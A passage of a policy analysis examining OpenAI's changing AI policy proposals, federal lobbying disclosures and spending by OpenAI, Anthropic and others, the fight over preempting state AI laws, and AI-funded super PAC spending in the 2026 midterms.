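The biggest change is in what OpenAI thinks could go wrong. In 2025 OpenAI worried that America would build too little AI. In 2026 it still wanted to build quickly, but it also expected some Americans to lose from AI and wanted government to compensate them. As late as October 2025, in its submission to the White House, OpenAI was still asking mainly for factories, 100 gigawatts of new energy a year and training for workers.

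The two documents differ partly because they had different audiences. The March submission answered a request from an administration that disliked regulation, whereas the April paper also had to interest Democrats and a worried public. More capable models were probably another reason, as the researchers who worked on the paper said. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, which favours stricter regulation, is more critical. Kak says that public fear made it untenable for technology companies to oppose every rule, so their next best move was "to place yourself in the driver's seat".

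OpenAI's proposed bargain with government has changed less than the language it uses to describe it. In its 2025 documents, OpenAI proposed that developers share information and let federal experts test their models, and that Washington shield them in return from state laws on the same risks. In March 2025 it suggested "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute to fill this role. The administration renamed the institute CAISI a few months later, and the April 2026 paper proposes strengthening it. By June 2026 OpenAI also accepted mandatory evaluations as part of a federal framework, but it still wanted preemption of state laws in exchange. The April paper's limits on government use of AI also have a precedent in the Blueprint, which opposed governments using AI "to amass power and control their citizens".

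### Cover for doing nothing?

Anton Leicht objects that the April ideas are fundamental changes to society and "heavy political lifts", so they won't come about just because OpenAI has described them. If a company asks for a new social contract but doesn't lobby for it, the request mainly serves as a reply to people who want something smaller. A legislator who proposes an incident-reporting law can be told that the moment calls for bolder thinking, and then neither happens, which is what Leicht means by cover for "regulatory nihilism".

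Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that OpenAI shifts attention from its present products to problems that will arise only with superintelligence. For example, OpenAI urges respect for labour rights while authors and journalists are suing it over their work. Salvaggio also recalls that OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI. By his account, the team got 1 to 2 percent, on ageing hardware, before the company dissolved it. OpenAI could have kept that promise without anyone else's approval. The April paper then asked governments to support similar research.

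In Tech Policy Press, Paul Nemitz, a former director at the European Commission, criticizes the New Deal comparison. Roosevelt's reforms, which industrialists fought, gave workers bargaining rights and put legal duties on companies. OpenAI's proposals are mostly voluntary, and Nemitz notes that they leave out antitrust enforcement and data privacy. Some of his other evidence is weaker because it concerns lobbying by Microsoft, which is a major shareholder in OpenAI but has its own interests.

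Nemitz also suspects that the paper's promises will never bind anybody, and that OpenAI wants audits because only rich companies could afford them, which would protect it from new competitors. These suspicions are in tension, because a company that wanted audits for that reason would campaign hard for a law requiring them.

### Or a useful offer from an interested party?

The paper's more sympathetic readers also think OpenAI has a stake in the debate. Velasco called the company "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". But she thinks most governments still wrongly treat AI as a technology problem rather than a structural change in the economy, and that the paper corrects this mistake. Noema found the paper more visionary than anything public bodies had produced.

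Soribel Feliz gave OpenAI credit for writing the ideas down, but had already heard them at nine Senate forums on AI in 2023 and 2024. In Feliz's view, they still lack a mechanism for carrying them out. If Feliz is right, OpenAI mainly contributed its prominence. That is worth something, since a proposal to tax capital gains sounds different when it comes from a company whose investors would pay the tax.

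Nathan Calvin, who liked several of the safety ideas, hoped that the paper would lead to "more constructive engagement" in place of attacks on politicians who push the same policies. Searchlight Institute said that OpenAI had publicly supported something like Searchlight's own plan for a grid fund, and that "Congress shouldn't forget that". Even if OpenAI is not sincere, a senator can quote the paper back at the company's lobbyists. This works less well if the text is vague, because OpenAI can say that it meant a different kind of fund or tax.

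A related dispute is over how much companies should help write the rules. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, told Chalfant that AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security replied that officials often know too little about AI to ask the right questions. Both can be right, because a regulator needs OpenAI's test results to write a sensible audit rule but doesn't need OpenAI to decide which models the rule covers.

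### What each reading predicts

Kak's remark suggests a third possibility between cover and good faith, in which OpenAI accepts binding rules but tries to influence them. The three possibilities imply different behaviour by OpenAI after April.

| Test | Cover for inaction | Steering the rules | Good-faith offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding safety bills | Opposes them, or says to wait for Congress | Backs those close to its current practice | Also backs some that would cost it a lot |
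| Preemption | Wants it even without strong federal rules | Wants it in exchange for rules it helped to shape | Accepts stricter state laws until federal ones match them |
| Taxes on AI profits | Never gets beyond general ideas | Asks for neutral treatment | Endorses a bill with actual rates |
| Politicians who write AI safety laws | Its leaders pay to defeat them | Its leaders oppose the stricter ones | The attacks stop |
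| Unwelcome results from grants | Ignores them | Promotes only the helpful ones | Publishes a response and changes its position |

Support for audits is weak evidence of a company's motives, because a company would offer it whether it was acting in good faith or trying to steer the rules. Support for a specific tax on AI profits would be stronger evidence. A reader might start out thinking the two motives equally likely, and guess that a company acting in good faith has a 40 percent chance of endorsing such a tax within a year, while one that only wants to steer the rules has a 5 percent chance. An endorsement would then make good faith 8 times as likely as steering. A year without one would make steering only about 1.6 times as likely as good faith, since even a sincere company might not ask for a particular tax on itself.

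The first column already fits the evidence on safety poorly, because OpenAI has backed audits in Illinois and, as Stanciuc reported, mandatory national rules. OpenAI's behaviour on taxes looks more like steering, since in its June agenda it asked for neutral treatment and made no firm promise on tax reform.

The test on politicians is harder to interpret because executives give their own money. Brockman could, without any decision by OpenAI, fund attacks on a candidate whose law the company supports. But given Lehane's reported role in Leading the Future, OpenAI can't disclaim all responsibility for the super PAC's choices.

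## Lobbying in Washington and the states

OpenAI can lobby officials for the ideas in its April paper or against stricter ones. Federal law requires the company to report some of this lobbying every quarter. Such reports show that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending more on lobbying in Washington than ever, but they contain little about what either company asks for.

### What federal disclosures cover

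The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 applies to a company once it employs a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. The company must estimate its spending to the nearest $10,000 and list its lobbyists, the subjects they lobbied on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. It doesn't have to name the officials, date the meetings or state which side it took on a bill.

An employee counts as a lobbyist only after contacting officials more than once and spending at least 20 percent of their working time on lobbying over three months. A chief executive can therefore meet cabinet secretaries without being listed as a lobbyist. Altman's talks with Lutnick and Bessent about a government stake in OpenAI could easily fall short of that threshold.

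Companies fill in the same lobbying form with very different levels of detail. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the last quarter of 2025, names four lobbyists and describes the company's main business as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the second quarter of 2026, lists 14 bills on subjects from chip exports to AI's effect on jobs, but doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted any of them to pass.

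OpenAI published the April paper that same quarter. It disclosed lobbying on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). None of these topics is about taxes, unemployment benefits or a wealth fund. OpenAI may have raised those ideas under the general heading of AI, or through people who don't count as lobbyists, but the disclosed topics don't show that it did.

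Companies can also buy advice without anyone reporting it. The defence company TurbineOne pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for help with its message on AI, but Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for the company, so the fees stay private, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

Federal lobbying reports also don't cover state ballot campaigns, so OpenAI reported its sponsorship of the children's safety coalition to California instead. The $10 million it pledged to the campaign is more than four times what it reported spending on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

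### Spending by quarter

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI spent $1.02 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, almost double what it spent a year earlier. Anthropic (2026) declared $1.56 million for the same period, up from $360,000. The table also includes second-quarter figures, which Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) took from the companies' filings. Nvidia's first-quarter figure comes from Tech Oversight, a campaign group.

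| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | First half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.20 million | $2.22 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | $1.97 million | $3.53 million |
| Nvidia | $1.3 million | $1.25 million | about $2.6 million |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | about $13.1 million |

Meta spent nearly six times as much as OpenAI, though it also lobbies on privacy and children's use of social media. These sums are small compared with the industry's election spending, which Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts at over $180 million for the midterms.

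The third-quarter total is less certain. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, gives $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together, 22 percent more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added outside lobbying firms' reports to the companies' own. The law requires a company's own total to include what it pays those firms, so adding them would count some money twice. If the 22 percent rise is right, the companies' own reports for the third quarter should total about $5.4 million. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

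Bloomberg Government's much larger figure for AI lobbying in 2025, almost $130 million, counts only fees paid to outside firms, not companies' spending on their own staff. Firms don't have to divide their fees by subject, so a client's whole payment can count even if AI was only one of five topics. The total also includes spending by opponents of the AI companies, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which paid lobbyists more than $1 million.

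Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported that AI lobbying brought in more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, yet Bloomberg Government had called a lower figure, $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025, a record. The two analyses must have counted different things, so their figures can't be combined into a single trend.

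Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 lobbyists, about a quarter of all those registered federally, worked on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025. The count includes lobbyists who mentioned AI in only one lobbying report, and the clients include Walmart and the American Hospital Association, so it is better evidence of how many industries AI affects than of how many people lobby for AI companies. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists for six of the largest technology companies, including OpenAI, in the second quarter of 2026.

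### Who lobbies for OpenAI

Four days after the April paper came out, Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. It described a global operation modelled on political campaigns. Lehane has experience in political work, having served in Bill Clinton's White House and on Al Gore's presidential campaign before joining Airbnb.

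OpenAI also pays an outside firm, Miller Strategies, according to the Revolving Door Project. The firm's founder, Jeff Miller, is a prominent Republican fundraiser, so OpenAI has well-connected people from both parties working for it.

Anthropic has hired from government too. Three of the seven lobbyists it listed in the first quarter of 2026 were new, and all three had worked in government. One had been President Joe Biden's liaison to the Senate, and another had left a House Democrat's office that January.

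### Preemption of state laws

Preemption is a good test of what lobbying can achieve because the request was public, Congress voted on it, and leading AI companies took opposite sides.

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws for developers that cooperated with federal testers. In May, Altman told a Senate committee that it would be very hard to comply with 50 different sets of rules. House Republicans then went further than OpenAI's request, with a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years without requiring anything of developers in return. OpenAI and Google pushed for the ban while Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The House passed the bill by one vote.

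The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ban. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected to it, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on copying musicians' voices. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years had failed before the vote. Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill later that year, but the final text did not include it.

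Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome and to restrict some federal broadband money for states that had them.

Tanglis and O'Grady describe the order as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. But a governor who needs broadband money may hesitate to sign a new AI law. The order also called for draft legislation, and by April 2026 the administration had its own policy blueprint for regulating AI.

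In the April paper, OpenAI doesn't ask Congress to override state laws, and its plan for a stronger CAISI leaves open whether California could keep stricter rules. OpenAI didn't return to preemption until its June agenda. The omission made the April paper easier for Democrats to support, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

By early December 2026, 21 months after OpenAI's submission, Congress had still not passed the preemption law the industry wanted. The industry had obtained an executive order that puts pressure on states. Meanwhile, states had kept passing their own AI laws.

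### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has supported safety laws earlier and more often than OpenAI. It endorsed California's SB 53 before the bill passed, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ten-year ban on state regulation. But in 2024 it asked California to weaken SB 1047, partly by limiting the state's power to act before a model had caused harm. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not endorse it.

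Some of Anthropic's lobbying also fits its commercial interests. The company favours tighter controls on exports of AI chips to China, and its filings list several bills on the subject. The controls may be good for national security, but they would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They had several reasons:

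- The government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- The outside evaluators who test models would not need a licence.
- The bill would override some state laws.

The word "imminent" could make the first power hard to use. If testers found that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, but nobody knew of a planned attack, a judge could accept that the model was dangerous and still refuse to block it.

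Anthropic's opposition to preemption in 2025 does not alone make the draft hypocritical, because the 2025 ban would have removed state laws without a federal standard to replace them, and the draft at least included one. But if the federal standard is weak, overriding state laws could leave people with less protection than they have now. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Drafts contain mistakes, but preemption had been among the most disputed questions in AI policy for over a year, so Anthropic had good reason to check that clause carefully.

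The public learned about the draft from a leak, and the company's lobbying reports would not necessarily have revealed it. The second-quarter report lists "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", an entry broad enough to cover writing a bill and giving it to congressional staff.

### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table shows their main differences, with Anthropic's leaked draft in the last row.

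| Proposal | Who is behind it | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | A group that includes one Republican | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
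| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | A court test of imminent catastrophic risk, and preemption of some state laws |

OpenAI has come closest to supporting the FRONTIER Act, since Lehane praised the July draft that Trahan wrote with Obernolte, a Republican. But it is unclear how much of that draft remains in Trahan's revised bill, and OpenAI does not appear to have endorsed the new version.

OpenAI does not appear to have endorsed the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act either, although both overlap with its requests. The MONITOR Act would go further than the mandatory evaluations OpenAI wants by requiring approval. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities resemble Pachocki's, except that the government could enforce them. Most of that act's measures would take 18 months to start, a long time given how soon Pachocki thinks AI could speed up its own development.

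All three proposals conflict with OpenAI's wish for preemption, so the company has a reason to withhold support even if it likes the safety rules. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

### What did the lobbying change?

The clearest sign of OpenAI's influence on federal policy is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It set up a voluntary system in which developers let the government examine models for up to 30 days before release. The Revolving Door Project, a critic of corporate influence, writes that OpenAI backed the order and worked on it with the White House. Its account does not establish which provisions would have been different without OpenAI.

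OpenAI also did not get exactly the system it had supported. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

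Anthropic's report for that quarter lists contacts with the Commerce and Treasury departments, which its first-quarter report did not. The government let Anthropic restore the models on 1 July. Lobbying may have helped, but so may technical answers to the government's security concerns. Anthropic's filings also list the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, but it had no comparable success on that issue. An appeals court upheld the label in September, and that ruling still stood in mid-November. Anthropic outspent OpenAI throughout the first half of the year but had much worse relations with the administration, so lobbying spending is a poor guide to how well a company gets on with the government.

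Personal access may matter more than spending. Issue One points out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia sit on a White House advisory council on AI. It also alleges that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, from testifying at a Senate hearing on children's safety in July. If so, Meta and Google received a benefit that would be hard to link to any sum in a lobbying report.

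Tanglis and O'Grady also claim more broadly that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their data can't establish this, because the number of lobbyists would also rise if Congress were considering more AI bills. Anthropic supports some regulation and spends more on lobbying than OpenAI, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

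Still, lobbyists usually find it easier to stop a bill than to pass one. The industry needed majorities in both chambers to override state laws, and it lost 99 to 1 in the Senate. To stop a safety bill, it may need only a committee chair who never schedules a vote. Members had introduced at least 99 AI bills in this Congress by October, according to a count that POGO cites. Most will probably expire without a vote, as most bills on any subject do, so it is hard to tell how many of them lobbyists stopped.

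## Election spending by groups funded from the AI industry

Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which takes the figure from the writer Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. That is nearly four times what OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta together reported spending on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

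Most of the money came from two networks that disagree about regulation. The table gives each network's own fundraising totals, from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (both 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without a strong federal standard |
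| Largest known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, whose money may not go to candidate elections |
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |

### Who pays for Leading the Future

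Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Fortune (2025) reported that the group hoped to repeat the success of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake built up a large reserve and spent it on ads supporting industry-friendly candidates in both parties and opposing candidates who wanted rules the industry disliked. In 2024 it helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio.

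The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, gave Leading the Future $50 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In a later article, Stan attributes $25 million each to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, which is probably the same money. The Brockmans gave Leading the Future $25 million, separately from their $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. The Brennan Center also names the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale as supporters.

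The network's claim of $140 million is hard to reconcile with these gifts. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* put the total at just over $75 million in late June. The higher figure may include pledges, as well as gifts to an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give another $25 million in early 2026, but they did not. In June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that the super PAC had become a distraction for them.

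The network had spent $23.5 million on races by 22 June, according to figures WYSU (2026) reported from the research group OpenSecrets. It then spent about $10 million on the general election, bringing the total to at least $33 million. It had just over $20 million left.

### Is it OpenAI's super PAC?

News reports often treat Leading the Future as an arm of OpenAI, as in the Axios headline *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). OpenAI rejected this description in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026). The company wrote that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. It also wrote that it does not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations".

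The known donations support OpenAI's first point. Campaign Legal Center lists OpenAI among the companies and people behind the $180 million it counts from the industry, but the donations to Leading the Future that reporters have traced came from OpenAI's president and from investors, not from the company.

The statement is less candid about Chris Lehane, who is in charge of OpenAI's policy work as head of global affairs. It names only the Brockmans, but Lehane was one of several people who advised on setting up Leading the Future and its affiliates, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The denial may be literally true, since Lehane could have helped design the network in 2025 without OpenAI directing it in 2026, but it leaves out his involvement. The Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the company, goes further and calls the super PAC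 Lehane's "brainchild".

Leading the Future also encouraged the confusion by saying in its launch announcement that it represented "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators" (Piper 2026, *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*).

OpenAI also wrote that political groups should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing, or passing off a company's campaign as a grassroots one. That criticism applies to OpenAI's own children's safety coalition, which recruited charities that said they didn't know OpenAI was behind it. OpenAI's claim to have funded no "campaigns" is true only if ballot measures don't count as campaigns.

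Some of OpenAI's own staff support the other side. In July they pledged a combined total of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that wants stricter AI rules. That is less than 1 percent of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future. The Guardrails Alliance says pressure from inside and outside OpenAI changed Brockman's mind, though it has an interest in taking the credit.

### Advertisements that rarely mention AI

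The super PACs buy television time, online advertising and leaflets. Both networks' advertisements largely leave out AI and focus on immigration, Trump and health care, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*. For example, Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a candidate in New York, over his earlier job at Palantir, whose software US immigration authorities use. Lonsdale, who supports the super PAC, cofounded Palantir.

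Advertising on issues other than AI makes sense if the aim is to elect a friendly legislator, since few voters choose a candidate for their AI policy. But a win does not show what the public thinks about AI regulation, because a voter who liked an advertisement about border security has not endorsed preemption.

It is also hard to find out who makes the advertisements. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. American Mission paid $17.4 million to one, Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big paid $21.3 million to another, Lantern Production Consultants. Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint in May, arguing that the law requires committees to disclose the consultants, pollsters and advertisers they pay. Leading the Future has said its methods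 are legal. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which would rule on the complaint, had too few members in October to do so.

### Public First and Anthropic's restricted gifts

Public First started a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. Its main organization is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which has three affiliated super PACs. One of its leaders is Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Besides defending state laws, the group wants AI companies to be more transparent and the government to control exports of AI chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

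Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says both gifts are for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic funds one of the networks as a company, but it doesn't directly pay for that network's election advertising.

The restriction matters less than it seems because money is interchangeable. If Anthropic pays for $5 million of policy work that other donors would have covered, Public First Action can give $5 million of those donors' money to a super PAC. The nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It doesn't have to name its other donors, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's gifts helped it give that money.

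Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally donated $1 million to Public First's bipartisan super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million.

Meta spends company money, mainly on state elections. In February, The New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races through several committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California. States are an obvious target because they have led on AI regulation for the past three years (Jenkins 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

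### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, a Democrat in New York's State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and ran for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was leaving. In November 2025 Leading the Future promised to keep Bores out of Congress because of the bill and threatened to "aggressively oppose" politicians in other states who took the same approach. Governor Hochul had not yet signed the act, so the threat came while it could still be weakened, though there is no evidence that it influenced her.

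Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such campaigns are partly "about sending a signal to other politicians" (*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). If a few million dollars could end the career of a state legislator who wrote an AI law, others might decide not to write one.

By mid-February, Leading the Future's network had spent $1.1 million attacking Bores, and Public First had responded with $450,000 in support of him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the end of the race, the pro-regulation groups had spent far more. Published totals differ mainly because some include other super PACs that supported Bores.

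| Count | Against Bores | For Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge, the two networks only | Not given separately | Not given separately | $21.3 million |
| Stan, the two networks only | over $8.1 million | about $15 million | about $23 million |
| Politico, all pro-regulation super PACs | $8 million | over $18 million, about $12 million of it from Public First | over $26 million |
| Rogelberg, all pro-regulation super PACs | $8 million | $19 million | $27 million |

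*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) draws on FEC records. If Leading the Future spent $8.1 million of that $21.3 million, Public First spent about $13.2 million, which is between Politico's figure and Stan's.

On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, by 39 percent to 35. The Revolving Door Project puts the margin at just over 4,000 votes, which implies that roughly 100,000 people voted and that the two networks spent about $200 per vote cast.

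Lasher's win gave Leading the Future the result it wanted, but the group did not celebrate. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wants a moratorium on new data centres. "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," Lasher told the two AI companies in the victory speech. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures, wrote that Leading the Future should arguably have supported Bores.

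Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attacks backfired. Calvin told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. The attacks made Bores better known, but so did the favourable advertisements that Public First and its allies paid for, so backlash can't explain the whole rise. The attacks may even have helped defeat Bores, who would have won if a little over 2,000 of Lasher's voters had switched. Advertising worth $8 million could have changed that many votes, but so could the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave to support Lasher, or Nadler's endorsement.

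The campaign was less effective as a warning to other politicians. Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money AI safety groups could raise. Kovacevich dismissed this as spin. Still, a legislator considering an AI bill now knows that opponents might spend $8 million and that supporters might spend even more. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

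### The November results

White's widely quoted figure of $250 million covers midterm spending by both crypto and AI groups. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts crypto's share at $170 million, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Crypto groups accounted for an even larger share of the $74.7 million that *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted on the losing side of competitive races. They spent more than $64 million of it in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown was elected to the Senate again.

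The next table leaves out crypto money. Its figures come from White, except for Montana, where the source is Stan. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group outside the two main networks.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
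| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Marques lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 from You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Rutinel won |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary; $612,000 from the Guardrails Alliance against Buckhout | Buckhout lost |
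| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 from Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (R) | Too close to call on 4 November |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Ashley Hinson (R) | Hinson lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Marshall lost |

In the races that had been called, AI groups spent about $7.6 million on the losing side and $2.5 million on the winning side. More than half of the $7.6 million went to Graham, whom the Democratic winner, Annie Andrews, had called "Data Center Darline". Stan gives a higher figure for Graham, $4.8 million from two super PACs linked to Leading the Future.

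These are small sums for groups that spent $79 million. A few days before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. That may be true of Leading the Future, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Public First, whose call for stricter rules should have been popular, had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October. Cost may partly explain why both groups spent so little. National parties and their allies spend heavily on close general elections, so a million dollars stands out less there than in a primary.

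### How to win 93 races out of 100

CNBC reported that by the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries, one, Jesse Jackson Jr., had lost, and two races were undecided. Public First later called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

A super PAC can win most of its races by backing likely winners, even if its money has no effect. If it supports 90 candidates who each have a 98 percent chance of winning and 10 who have an even chance, it can expect about 93 wins. Fairshake, the crypto network, said in November that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

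The date of the count matters too. Buckhout was one of Leading the Future's successes in March and lost in November.

Donors may fund a candidate who is going to win anyway because they care more about the legislator's gratitude for $500,000 of help than about the seat. In a district that one party dominates, the primary also decides who goes to Congress. Fox News reported that Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to candidates in three such Republican primaries. Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates, so their victories would be weak evidence that the money helped. One of the two was Aaron Flint, and the race in his "reliably Republican" Montana district was still too close to call the morning after the general election.

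### What the results show about money

Democrats won control of Congress, and the result in Montana reflects how good the election was for them. Yglesias (2026) writes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the country voted a little over four points more Democratic than public polls had suggested. Almost all the candidates whom AI groups supported in the closest races were Republicans, and many would probably have lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements. The results followed party more closely than AI policy. Marques lost in Alabama despite support from the network that wants more regulation, and Graham lost despite support from the one that wants less.

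Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing these candidates with similar Republicans who got none, and there are too few races to do that well. The comparison would also be skewed because the super PACs chose some candidates who were bound to win and others who were in trouble. Experiments avoid this problem. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments, mostly on canvassing, phone calls and mail, and estimated that the average effect on whom people vote for in general elections was about zero. They found that persuasion was more likely to work in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't follow their party. By that standard, the AI networks' decision to spend mostly in primaries was sensible.

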